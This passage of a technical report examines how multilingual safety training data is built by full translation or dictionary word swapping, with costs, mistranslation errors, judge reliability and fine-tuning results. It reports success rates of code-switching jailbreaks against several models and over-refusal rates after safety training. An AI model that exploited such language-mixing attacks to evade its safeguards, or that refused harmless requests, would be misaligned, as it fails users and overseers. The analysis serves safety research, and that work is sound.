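A developer with a small model and some hardware can spend much less. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model for English and ten Indian languages, using about 25,000 examples per language. They started from Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and ran all their experiments on two Nvidia T4 graphics cards with 14.5 GB of memory each. To fit the model in that memory, they compressed its weights to four bits each and trained only a small set of added weights.

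Word swapping can keep the training set small, because one example can contain words from several languages. Suppose the developer keeps the 10,000 pairs, replaces 30% of the words in each prompt with words drawn from all 20 languages, and leaves the responses in English. The training set would grow only from 2.5 million tokens to about 2.65 million. But a 200-character prompt has about 33 words, so the whole set would contain only about 100,000 replaced words, or 5,000 for each language. Full translation would cost more largely because it would give each language much more text, about 330,000 words of prompts in complete sentences.

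Making a separate mixed copy for each language would give 20 times as many replaced words, but also 20 times as many training tokens. Training would then cost about half as much as it would with full translation, since most of the text would still be in English.

### Professional translation and proofreading

XSafety, a test set of 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, is a useful comparison because *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports the cost of checking the translations. Thirteen of the test set's 14 categories came from a Chinese collection and one from an English collection. The researchers ran every prompt through Google Translate. Professional translators from a data annotation company then proofread the results in two rounds, changing 15.5% in the first and 3.4% in the second. Finally, the researchers inspected a random tenth of the data, and more than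 99% of it passed.

The two rounds of proofreading cost $3,000, or about 12 cents for each of the 25,200 translations (2,800 prompts in nine other languages). If the rounds cost the same and the percentages refer to whole prompts, each change cost about 38 cents in the first round and $1.75 in the second. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore prefer to proofread twice as much data once.

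At the same rate, proofreading the 200,000 translated pairs in the example would cost about $24,000, six times what Google Cloud would charge to translate them. The actual cost would probably be several times higher, because XSafety has no responses to check and many of its prompts are a single sentence. Having people translate all 33 million words from scratch would cost about $3.3 million, assuming a rate of 10 cents per word.

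Checking a sample is much cheaper. Proofreading 500 pairs in each of the 20 languages would cost about $1,200 at XSafety's rate. If 15% of the translations needed changes, a sample of this size would estimate that share to within about three percentage points in each language. The developer could then drop the languages with poor results or pay to proofread them fully. Most of the errors in the other languages would remain in the data.

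XSafety covers languages with many native speakers, for which professional translators are relatively easy to find. Neuwinger and colleagues write that the main obstacles to creating multilingual safety data include the cost and slowness of recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work. Recruitment is likely to be slowest and most expensive for low-resource languages, where automatic checks are also least reliable.

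### Which languages translators and dictionaries cover

Google Cloud Translation supports 189 languages, according to Globalization Partners. Other sources count about 250, possibly because they refer to Google's consumer app rather than the paid service. Either number is a small fraction of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, but it includes nearly all the most widely spoken ones. Support for a language doesn't guarantee good translations, and many of the newer additions have little text for a translation system to learn from.

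Dictionaries exist for many languages that no commercial translator supports, because linguists, missionaries and schools have compiled word lists for centuries. The claim that word swapping reaches languages that translation cannot is based on these dictionaries. It is plausible because a program can insert words from a list in any language, and a few thousand entries take far less work to produce than the text needed to train a translator.

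Published tests of dictionary swapping cover far fewer languages than the 189 that Google Cloud can translate. According to Mazumder and Anil, swapping improved transfer from English on five ordinary language tasks in 19 languages, and a version that chose words to fit their context worked in more than 30. None of these tasks involved teaching a chat model to refuse.

Even where a dictionary exists, it may not be usable. The program needs a digital file with one translation per line, and many dictionaries are scanned books with long explanatory entries. The dictionary also has to contain the words used in the data. A list of 1,000 basic words could cover much of a prompt, because a few common words account for most of any text, but it could still lack "malware", "overdose" and "ransom", so the harmful words would stay in English.

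The chat model also needs some earlier training in the language. If it has had very little, it has to learn the swapped-in words from the safety data alone, and it learns nothing about the language's sentence structure. Languages without a translator tend to have the least text online, so the model is also least likely to have been trained on them.

Finally, the developer has to test whether the training worked, using prompts written wholly in the target language. Where no translator exists, speakers of the language have to write these prompts. Those speakers could also write or correct some training prompts, so avoiding translation saves less than it first appears to. For a language with a dictionary but no translator, a sensible plan would be to combine mixed examples with a few hundred prompts written by speakers.

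Some safety training also carries over to languages absent from the data, as Neuwinger and colleagues found for chat models. Bramhecha and colleagues tested their guard model on Assamese, Dogri, Maithili, Konkani, Nepali and Sanskrit, none of which it was trained on. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed harmful items and false alarms. The model averaged 0.88 for labelling prompts in its training languages, and its scores in the new languages ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali.

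Bramhecha and colleagues describe the loss as about 4% to 8%, but the prompt scores in Konkani and Dogri are 13 and 11 points below the average for the training languages. Most of the new languages are close relatives of a training language, such as Konkani of Marathi and Maithili of Hindi. Transfer may therefore be weaker for a language with no relatives in the training data.

### Where language models can write mixed text

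A language model writes natural mixed text only in language pairs that it handles well. Mazumder and Anil cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT wrote fluent Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, but performed poorly when mixing English and Tamil. Both mixes are spoken in Singapore, so the difference probably comes from the languages rather than the setting. Singlish vocabulary is mostly English, while Tamil has its own script and a grammar very different from that of English.

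Results for Hinglish, the common mixture of Hindi and English, were also weak in 2023. *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers* (Zhang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on translation between Hinglish and English using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 scored 27.64 from Hinglish into English but only 4.32 from English into Hinglish, where models trained for the task reached no more than 13.90. The scores probably understate the quality somewhat, since there are many acceptable ways to mix and spell the same sentence.

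Some failures were obvious, however. mT0, an open multilingual model, often returned the sentence in English, even when given five examples of the task. A developer who didn't check for this would get unmixed copies of the English data and could mistake them for new training examples.

Current models are much stronger than those of 2023 and may do well in language pairs where the older ones failed. But a model that can chat in two languages still can't be relied on to mix them. Before paying for 200,000 mixed prompts, a developer can have bilingual speakers rate a few dozen in each pair.

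### Languages usually typed in Latin letters

Many people use Latin letters to type Hindi, Arabic and other languages normally written in another script. The Hindi word for "no" is नहीं, but in messages it appears as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nhi*. Every major translator supports Hindi, but the output is normally in the standard script. Fully translated safety data can therefore miss the way many Hindi speakers write to a chatbot.

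The developer can also convert the translated text into Latin letters (romanisation). At Google Cloud's standard rate, romanising 10 million characters of translated Hindi would cost $200, about as much as the translation itself. But an automatic system tends to spell a word the same way every time, so a model trained only on *nahin* gets no practice with *nhi*, another way people spell the same word.

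Word swapping handles this more easily. The developer can romanise the dictionary once and list several spellings for each word, and the program will pick among them at random. This adds almost nothing to the cost and exposes the model to varied spellings. The result also resembles real Hinglish in script, if not in grammar. A dictionary left in the standard script would put Devanagari words into English sentences, which is less common in casual messages.

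Languages written in the Latin alphabet can have a milder version of the problem. Standard Yoruba marks tones and some vowels with accents and dots, which many people omit when typing. A short program can make copies of the translated prompts without these marks for free.

Another option is to automatically convert romanised prompts into the standard script before the model reads them, so that its training on full translations applies. Mazumder and Anil report a test with Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters and digits. Classifiers that judged whether a text was positive or negative scored 76% after automatic conversion into Arabic script and 78% after conversion by hand. Losing a harmful word in conversion could matter more for safety than for this task, and the extra step would run on every message.

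### Harms specific to a culture

Neither method covers harms that are missing from the English data. If the English data contains no requests for help inciting violence over caste, translating it into Hindi won't produce any, and neither will replacing individual words with Hindi ones.

XSafety had the opposite problem. Its Chinese source contained prompts specific to China, such as a question that linked migrants in three Chinese cities to crime. XSafety removed these so the set would suit all ten languages, and asked the proofreaders to adapt any prompt whose harm didn't carry over to the target culture. This makes scores easier to compare across languages, but it leaves out the harms that differ most from place to place.

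To cover local harms, a developer has to find people who know them or have a model propose them. Neuwinger and colleagues used a model for their localised prompts and kept that part of the dataset small, partly because it cost more to produce.

Bramhecha and colleagues added data on caste, religion, social identity and regional norms from an existing safety dataset to generic harmful content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The generic and jailbreak items were in English, and the culture-specific ones were in Hindi. The researchers used Google Translate to translate all of them into the other languages. The culture-specific training data for Tamil was therefore translated from Hindi and may miss harms particular to Tamil speakers.

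The paper describes three training sets: generic data alone, generic plus culture-specific data, and both plus jailbreaks. This would be the right design for measuring what the culture-specific data adds. But the main results appear to come from one finished model, scored on different groups of test items:

| Test items | F1 for labelling prompts | F1 for labelling responses |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.867 | 0.869 |
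| Culture-specific | 0.852 | 0.825 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.923 | 0.936 |
| Generic and culture-specific | 0.865 | 0.860 |
| All | 0.880 | 0.885 |

Bramhecha and colleagues credit combining the data for the rise from the culture-specific row to the last row, but a simpler explanation is that the last row includes the jailbreaks, on which the model scored best. Similarly, the score for generic and culture-specific items together falls between the scores for the two groups, as it would if the same model had labelled both. The figures indicate that culture-specific items were harder for the model, especially when it had to judge a response, even though it had trained on similar data. They don't establish how much the culture-specific training data helped.

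The paper also reports that its model scored about 0.056 higher on average than CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard model. The two models differ in both dataset and training method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cultural content either.

Bramhecha and colleagues report a 0% over-refusal (false-alarm) rate on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming words. This result is weak evidence because it may be based on a single prompt. Their other percentages, such as 58.57% of unsafe prompts rejected and 58.67% accuracy overall, match a test that counted 449 prompts as unsafe and only one as safe.

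A clearer test would be to train two models on equal amounts of data, one with culture-specific items and one without, and score both on the same local prompts written by native speakers. The test would also need harmless prompts about the same subjects, because a model that learned to flag every mention of caste would catch the harmful requests but block a student's question about the history of caste.

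## What goes wrong in translation and in word swapping?

A mistranslated prompt may no longer fit its response, so errors in safety data are easiest to sort by what they would teach the model. Both full translation and word swapping can produce all the errors below.

| What happens | Example | What the model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The harm disappears but the refusal stays | "Hot-wire a car" becomes "warm a car" | To refuse a harmless request |
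| A harmless prompt comes to look harmful | "Kill a process" becomes "murder a process" | To help with an alarming request, or to refuse a harmless one if the developer relabels it |
| Slang becomes formal wording | "Weed" becomes "cannabis" | To refuse formal requests, but not the way people usually ask |
| The text becomes nonsense | "Kill my neighbour" becomes "switch off my neighbour" | To refuse text with no clear meaning |
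| The English label doesn't fit | A refusal depends on a word that is an insult only in English | The same wrong response in every target language |

### Lost harm, lost slang and inherited labels

Even careful translations contain such errors. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of MultiJail's translated prompts from 1 to 5. They found 40 prompts poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, 11% in all, even though MultiJail has a reputation for native translation.

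Several of the worst translations removed the harm from the prompt. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming up a car, and selling "drugs" to children became selling them "medicine". In Chinese, "How do I roofie someone's drink?" became a question about secretly drinking someone else's beverage. MultiJail is a test set, but the same mistakes could occur in training data.

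When slang becomes formal wording, the label is still correct, so checking labels won't reveal that the guard model gets no examples of the words people use. *CREST* (2025), a project that trained guard models for many languages, tried to prevent this softening. It told GPT-4.1, which translated into many of the low-resource languages, not to clean up the text in ways that make it seem less harmful. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it can't supply slang that the translation model never learned.

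Garbled prompts mostly waste training examples, but if most of them come with refusals, the model may learn to refuse whatever it doesn't understand in that language. Garbled prompts also distort tests. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that poor machine translation made models look safer than they were.

A label can also become wrong when the translation is perfect. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 perfectly translated prompts on which models were unexpectedly less safe than in English. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American racial categories. Five of those 12 also came across differently in the target culture, for example as less threatening or less specific. The sample is small, and a prompt that sounds less threatening may still deserve a refusal. One of the examples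 asks in Thai for a named American businessman's home address, which a model should refuse to give in any language.

Sometimes the label is already doubtful in English. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful MultiJail's 315 English prompts looked, it placed 45 of them in the two most benign categories. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. If a developer paired that question with a refusal, translating the pair accurately into 20 languages would add 20 more needless refusals to the dataset. Word swapping would also copy the mistake.

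### "How do I kill a Python process?"

This question is harmless because killing a process means stopping a running program. The right response explains how to do that, in English or in the target language.

Suppose a developer swaps words into Spanish using a dictionary with these entries:

- kill: *matar* (to kill), *asesinar* (to murder), *apagar* (to switch off, as in killing the lights)
- python: *pitón* (the snake)
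- process: *proceso*

The program picks among the translations of "kill" at random. It may pick *matar*, which Spanish-speaking programmers do use for processes, but it may also produce "How do I *asesinar* [murder] a Python process?" or "How do I kill a *pitón* [python snake] process?" *CoSDA-ML* (2020), which describes a swapping method of this kind, acknowledges that the chosen word may be wrong in context.

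If the program replaces each word with probability 0.3, *asesinar* appears in 10% of the mixed versions and *pitón* in 30%. At least one of them appears in 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. A bad dictionary entry can cause the same error in every prompt that contains the word, unlike a typing mistake.

If the developer keeps the helpful answer, training makes the model slightly more likely to help when a prompt contains *asesinar*. The effect on real questions about murder is probably small, because the rest of this prompt is about computing. The result could be worse if a checking model labels the prompt harmful because of *asesinar* and replaces the answer with a refusal. The model being trained would then learn to refuse ordinary programming questions.

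The same dictionary entry can damage harmful prompts. "How could I kill my neighbour without getting caught?" may become "How could I *apagar* my neighbour without getting caught?" A refusal is still the safest response, but the example now pairs a refusal with a verb that Spanish speakers use for switching off lamps and engines. If this happened often, the model might become more likely to refuse *¿Cómo apago el motor?* ("How do I switch off the engine?").

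A competent sentence translator would write *¿Cómo termino un proceso de Python?*, using the ordinary verb for ending something. It gets the sense right because a modern translation model computes each Spanish word from the whole English sentence, whereas the dictionary program does not use the surrounding words. In the translation model's training texts, "kill" near "process" was usually translated as *terminar* or *matar*, and "Python" in a computing question was usually left unchanged.

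Context doesn't always help a translator choose the right sense of a word. "How do I kill it?" doesn't show which sense of "kill" is meant, and some senses are too rare in the translator's training text for it to have learned them. "Hot-wire" and "roofie" are probably rare in most languages' translated texts, which would make them likely to be mistranslated. The Bengali prompt about selling drugs to children had plenty of context, but its translation still says "medicine". Translated safety data may therefore protect least against prompts whose harmful meaning depends on slang.

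Researchers have found similar dictionary errors in ordinary language tasks. In an example from *Data Augmentation Techniques for Machine Translation of Code-Switched Texts* (2023), a program replaced the Arabic for "turn on" with "kindle" in a sentence about a light. *Bilex Rx* (2023), a study of using dictionaries to improve translation models, describes the English verb "fool" being replaced with the French *sot* ("foolish") instead of *tromper* ("to deceive").

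*Bilex Rx* doesn't try to prevent such mistakes. It treats them as acceptable and suggests they might even teach the model to work out the right sense. This is plausible for translation, because the correct output sentence shows the model what the odd word should have meant. A helpful answer in safety data can do the same. For example, instructions for stopping a process make the meaning of the question clear. But "I can't help with that" fits any harmful prompt, so it doesn't show what the swapped word meant. The argument therefore applies better to the harmless half of the data than to the refusals, unless each refusal specifies what is being declined.

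A developer can also identify a word's sense before replacing it. *Code-Switching with Word Senses for Pretraining in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) does this with BabelNet, a multilingual database of word senses. The paper also warns against chaining dictionaries, such as Spanish to English and then English to Korean, because each look-up adds another chance of a wrong sense. A developer with English seed prompts can avoid the extra step by using dictionaries that translate directly from English into each target language.

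Taking the replacement words from a full translation should also prevent many wrong senses. *Investigating Lexical Replacements for Arabic-English Code-Switched Data Augmentation* (2022) found that aligning the text with its translation to choose replacements did better than using a dictionary in every evaluation, including speech recognition, translation and human ratings. Replacing whole phrases also did better than replacing single words. However, alignment carries over any mistake in the translation, so it would have copied "medicine" into the mixed prompt too.

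### How often translation changes the label

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, measured how often translation appears to change a label. They used GPT-5-mini to translate English test sets into 11 languages. They then had Gemma-3-12B classify 1,213 safety prompts as harmful or benign in English and in every translation, giving it one version of a prompt at a time.

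The classifier gave the translation the same label as the English original for 92.6% of the prompts. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% benign after translation, ranging from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian. The overall mismatch rate of 7.4% is an average of this rate and the rate at which benign prompts were relabeled harmful, so the second rate must be higher than 7.4%.

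Translation errors probably caused only some of these changes, because even in English the judge agreed with the original labels just 88.7% of the time. Its agreement on the translations averaged about 86.7%. The drop of two percentage points roughly indicates how much translation damaged the labels, although changes in opposite directions can partly cancel out. The 11 languages include Bengali but none with as little text as Somali, for which the losses may be larger.

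The type of prompt mattered much more than the language. On StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful requests, the verdicts matched 99.2% of the time. They matched only about 90% of the time on XSTest and JBB-Behaviors, which both include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Some of that difference comes from the judge, since these prompts are hard to classify in English too. But developers need such prompts to prevent over-refusal, even though they are the hardest to check and the most affected by small changes of meaning.

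Bad translations appear to explain little of why models are less safe in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much less safely models handled each translated prompt than expected, given the prompt's difficulty in English, the language and the models' general safety. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in this gap, but severe mistranslations were unusually common among the most extreme cases.

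Even there, mistranslation may not be the whole explanation. The hot-wiring question had one of the largest gaps in Bengali, where the translation was wrong, but the gap was almost as large in Thai, where the raters didn't find a severe mistranslation. These results concern models' replies to test prompts, and the same errors in training data could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Human and machine translation in mixed prompts

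Yoo and colleagues compared human and machine translations as source material for code-switching by testing six models on both versions of CSRT. One version starts from MultiJail's human translations, and in the other a language model does the translating as well as the code-switching. The table gives the attack success rate and comprehension, which is the share of replies that showed the model had understood the request and responded relevantly.

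| Model | Attack success, human translations | Attack success, machine translations | Comprehension, human | Comprehension, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 29.52% | 22.70% | 65.40% | 79.37% |
| GPT-4o | 26.03% | 23.46% | 67.22% | 87.30% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.18% | 3.17% | 80.25% | 89.94% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 33.63% | 31.78% | 78.11% | 84.31% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 46.74% | 41.11% | 85.14% | 85.14% |
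| Mistral (7B) | 43.17% | 35.27% | 70.18% | 82.15% |

The machine-made prompts were generally easier to understand and less successful as attacks, though the difference in success was negligible for Claude and could be chance for Llama. They still succeeded more often than the plain English prompts on all six models, which are from 2024 or earlier.

Yoo and colleagues suppose that the human translators used slang and jargon, which refer to the harmful subject indirectly, while the language model used formal, direct words that are easier to recognise as harmful. If so, machine-translated training data would have a serious weakness, because the model being trained would practise mostly on the prompts that are easiest to refuse.

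The results fit this explanation, but the experiment can't isolate it, because the two sets differ in more than slang. For one set, GPT-4o mixed finished translations. For the other, it translated and mixed in a single step-by-step procedure, which could have changed the number of languages, the amount of English or the choice of words to switch. Translation errors are another possible explanation. Native speakers in Zhang and colleagues' study found faults in 11% of the MultiJail translations they rated, and such faults would also make mixed prompts harder to understand.

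The language model might also have made the requests less harmful. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because milder requests should have led to fewer refusals, but all six models refused the machine-made prompts more often, by 3 to 13 percentage points. To test the effect of slang, a researcher could have native speakers replace only the formal words in a set of mixed prompts with slang.

### Does unnatural mixed text matter?

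Yoo and colleagues argue that the "inherent incompleteness" of code-switching eases concerns about how natural their prompts are. People mix languages in irregular ways, so a strange-looking generated sentence might do little harm. The high success rates support this argument for attack prompts. But mixing languages lowered the share of prompts that GPT-3.5-turbo answered relevantly, from 94% in English to 65%. A prompt that the model misunderstands is less useful for training, since the model can't learn to connect its meaning with a refusal.

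Hamed, Vu and Habash (2025), in *The Impact of Code-switched Synthetic Data Quality is Task Dependent*, tested whether more natural mixed text gives better results. They generated mixed text from Arabic sentences and their English translations by several methods, including dictionary swapping, alignment and linguistic rules. Three annotators rated the naturalness of 150 of the generated sentences. The researchers compared these ratings with each method's results in translating mixed text into English and recognising mixed speech.

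For translation, naturalness correlated strongly with performance, at 0.92 when the training data contained no real mixed text and 0.97 when it did. For speech recognition, the correlation was not statistically significant, even when every method used the same set of sentences.

Dictionary swapping showed the difference between translation and speech recognition most clearly. It made translation worse than using no generated text, which Hamed and colleagues attribute to changes in meaning. But it improved speech recognition, reducing the share of wrongly recognised words from 64.5% to 62.4% in the setting without real mixed speech. The recogniser used the generated text only to estimate which sequences of words were likely, which apparently doesn't require every word to have the right sense.

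Like translation, refusal depends on meaning, which counts against the idea that mixed text can be of any quality. But a chat model only has to recognise that a request is harmful, while a translation system has to get the whole sentence right. *Cerrado puerta* is bad Spanish for "locked door", but it keeps the meaning and may do little damage. Replacing *droga* (an illegal drug) with *medicamento* (medicine) can leave a sentence natural but reverse the right response. For safety data, correct meaning probably matters more than natural grammar, and a naturalness rating doesn't separate the two.

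Hamed and colleagues studied one language pair and compared only a few methods, so their correlations rest on very few points. They also suggest a different explanation for the results, that quality may matter less when a model is as weak as their speech recogniser. It made mixing-related errors in 70% of the sentences they examined, compared with 25% for their translation system. A chat model that barely handles mixed text might therefore benefit even from crude examples. Mazumder and Anil surveyed 1,451 papers and found no controlled study of how the quality of generated mixed text affects what a model gains from it.

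### Checks and their blind spots

The simplest checks are programs that look for prompts left in the wrong language. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of their translations were still in English despite passing every format check. Most were short questions from XSTest. Checking the language works for full translation but not for word swapping, where most of the text is supposed to be English, so a developer can count the replaced words instead.

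Another common check is back-translation, which translates the text back into English and compares the result with the original. Al Sahili and colleagues point out that the second translator adds its own mistakes, so good translations can get low scores. A bad translation can also get a high score. English uses "drug" for both heroin and aspirin, so the wrong Bengali word could be translated back as "drug" and match the original. A translation that uses lively slang may come back as a different English expression and score lower than a stiff, literal one. In mixed text, the unchanged English words would keep the score high even if every replaced word were wrong.

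Other programs score a translation directly, but their scores agree poorly with native speakers' ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared scores from four such programs with their raters' judgments, using a correlation in which 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.29 for Bengali, 0.24 for Thai and 0.09 for Chinese. For mixed text, some researchers use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each word. Hamed and colleagues found no reliable relationship between perplexity and their annotators' ratings of naturalness.

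Native speakers can catch all of these errors, but developers usually ask them to read only a sample. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of refusal in several languages, human annotators proofread 100 randomly chosen prompts translated by Google Translate and found about 97% of the translations acceptable. With three faulty prompts in a sample of 100, the true share of faulty prompts could be from under 1% to about 8.5%, or roughly 60 to 850 in a set of 10,000. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the faults made a harmful prompt harmless. Reviewers therefore need to check separately whether the translation is correct and whether the attached response is still right.

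A model can check every translation, but its judgments depend on how the developer asks for them. When Al Sahili and colleagues showed Gemma the English prompt and its translation together, it judged the meaning or intent preserved in 99.6% of cases across all their test sets. When it labelled each version separately, it gave 7.4% of the safety prompts different labels in the two languages. Paired comparison probably overstates translation quality, while separate labelling probably understates it. Separate labelling is more useful for safety data because it produces a list of suspect translations for people to check.

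In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, a mismatch rate of 7.4% would put 14,800 translations on that list. At the rate XSafety paid for proofreading, checking them would cost about $1,800, compared with $24,000 for the whole set. The list would miss prompts that the judge mislabeled the same way in both languages. It would also miss nearly all the prompts whose slang had been translated into formal wording, because that doesn't change their labels.

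A judge can also approve too many prompts as harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues report that native and fluent speakers reviewing MSafeTemp rejected 35% of the "harmless" labels they checked, often because a softened or fictional version of a request still seemed harmful. If a developer paired such prompts with full answers, the model could learn to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction. Human reviewers should therefore check a larger share of the prompts labeled harmless than of those labeled harmful.

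## How much does fully translated safety data improve refusal?

In a large training experiment on four small open models, multilingual safety data cut the average attack success rate over 60 languages from as much as 21.5% to 3% or less. The rate also fell in languages absent from the training data, but most of the models got worse at mathematics and one began refusing many harmless requests. It is less clear how much translation contributed, because none of the models was trained on the same safety data in English alone. Smaller studies that made this comparison found a clear benefit from the other languages in some models and none in others.

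### The MSafeTemp experiments

Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Olmo-3-7B and two versions of Apertus-8B on MSafeTemp, their template-based dataset. They first ran one epoch of SFT on each model, using safety examples mixed with general instructions. They used the full mix of 2.26 million rows for the Apertus models and a 400,000-row sample with the same proportions for Llama and Olmo.

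The next stage was DPO, on pairs drawn from each model's own responses. Most of the pairs concerned harmless prompts, so this stage mainly trained the model to refuse less. If the model hadn't refused a harmless prompt, it was instructed to write a refusal, which became the rejected response.

In the main test, the models received HarmBench's 200 requests in 60 languages. These prompts came from the same template method as the training data, but with separate seeds, templates and fillings. The researchers measured over-refusal on the prompts' harmless counterparts and mathematical ability on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Each cell below gives the result before training, after SFT and after DPO, in percent.

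| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |

The fall in attack success is too large to be chance for the first three models. For Llama, the 95% confidence interval for attack success was 13.8% to 18.1% before training and 1.6% to 2.4% after it. Apertus-v1.5 already refused nearly all the harmful prompts, so its main gain was refusing fewer harmless ones.

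Llama and Olmo differ most in over-refusal. SFT made both more likely to refuse harmless prompts, and DPO almost reversed the change in Llama but not in Olmo. Olmo's over-refusal barely changed in English, from 10.3% to 10.1%, so the whole increase came from other languages. Over-refusal rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian, but only from 6.5% to 12.3% in Spanish. In Swahili and Estonian, Olmo seems to have learned to refuse without learning to tell harmful prompts from their harmless twins.

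Llama did less well on OR-Bench, a separate English test of over-refusal, where its refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Part of that rise may be justified, since the researchers' judge model classified about 20% of OR-Bench's prompts as harmful. Apertus-8B's refusal rate on the same test fell from 82.6% to 34.6%.

Some of the over-refusal after SFT also consisted of partial or hedged answers. When the researchers counted only complete refusals in a sample of replies from Llama and Apertus-8B, most of the over-refusal that SFT had added disappeared.

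### The loss in mathematics

Llama's GSM8K score fell by 15.5 points, a loss many developers would consider large. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general instructions in the mix may have been too weak, and some of their results with base models, which have had no chat training, support this. Training on the safety data alone barely changed the Apertus-v1.5 base model's score, from 67.6 to 66.8, but including the general instructions lowered it to 58.0. The Llama base model's score also held steady on the safety data alone, and Olmo's improved.

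The original Apertus base model lost about five points whether or not the general instructions were included in training, so they can't be the whole explanation. Leaving them out isn't a solution either, because the model scored 67.8 on an instruction-following test after training on the full mix and 46.8 after training on the safety data alone.

### Other prompts and other judges

The same method produced the training prompts and the HarmBench test prompts, so a model might learn to recognise their shared style, and the HarmBench results would then overstate the gain. The MultiJail results of Neuwinger and colleagues are a useful check because human translators wrote those prompts. Llama's attack success rate in MultiJail's nine languages other than English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. This is proportionally similar to Llama's reduction on HarmBench, but far fewer prompts changed from an unsafe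 answer to a safe one. In the three low-resource languages, the rate fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

The OpenAI model that judged the replies is another possible source of error, because a closely related model had checked the training data. The researchers had two Meta models relabel the replies to harmful prompts in a sample of 5,000. These agreed only moderately with the original judge on which answers were unsafe, scoring 0.40 and 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The original judge was stricter and counted more partial answers as unsafe.

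Training nevertheless reduced attack success under all three judges, in both Llama and Apertus-8B and on both sets of test prompts. The reductions were 8.4 to 13.7 percentage points with the original judge and 6.5 to 17.0 with the other two. The finding that training lowers attack success therefore seems reliable, but an exact figure such as 2.0% depends on how the judge scores partial answers.

### Languages left out of training

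MSafeTemp's training data covers 44 languages, which leaves 16 of the 60 test languages held out. Neuwinger and colleagues compared attack success in the two groups before and after SFT and DPO, leaving out English:

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |

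Many of the held-out languages have a close relative among the trained ones. Galician resembles Portuguese, for example, and Bosnian resembles Croatian. But refusal also improved in Basque, which has no known relatives. The success rate of attacks on Llama in Basque fell from 29.2% to 1.5%.

Apertus-8B improved less in Zulu and Hausa than its average suggests. Attack success fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, while every other held-out language ended at 2.1% or below. Training on a related language evidently doesn't guarantee a large improvement, since the training data included Swahili, which is related to Zulu. In Swahili itself, attack success fell from 13.9% to 1.4%.

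Including a language in the training data does not guarantee better refusal in that language. Amharic was included, yet the attack success rate against Olmo in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training, possibly because Olmo's Amharic was so poor before training that it could rarely produce a usable answer, harmful or not.

Over-refusal followed a different pattern from attack success. Averaged across languages, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 4.8% in the trained languages and from 4.0% to 6.8% in the held-out ones. It rose from 2.9% to 13.3% in Welsh and from 2.7% to 13.3% in Urdu. The averages are rough because some languages had few usable replies, but they suggest that refusal carried over to new languages more completely than the ability to recognise a harmless request.

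### Local references and jailbreaks

Before training, MSafeTemp's localised prompts succeeded less often than ordinary translations against most of the leading models Neuwinger and colleagues tested. But when the rest of the wording stayed the same, fewer than half of the requests that succeeded against a model in either version succeeded in both. A test made only of translations would therefore miss some failures.

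After training, the localised prompts almost never worked. The attack success rate for Apertus-8B fell from 10.5% to 0.1% in the trained languages and from 13.7% to 0.1% in the held-out ones. For Llama, it fell from 14.0% to 0.7% in the trained languages and from 10.5% to 1.3% in the held-out ones.

The SFT data contained 39,168 harmful localised prompts, and every model was trained on them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ordinary translations would have protected the models equally well against local harms. Results in the held-out languages hint that exact local knowledge isn't essential, since the training data contained no localised prompts in those languages.

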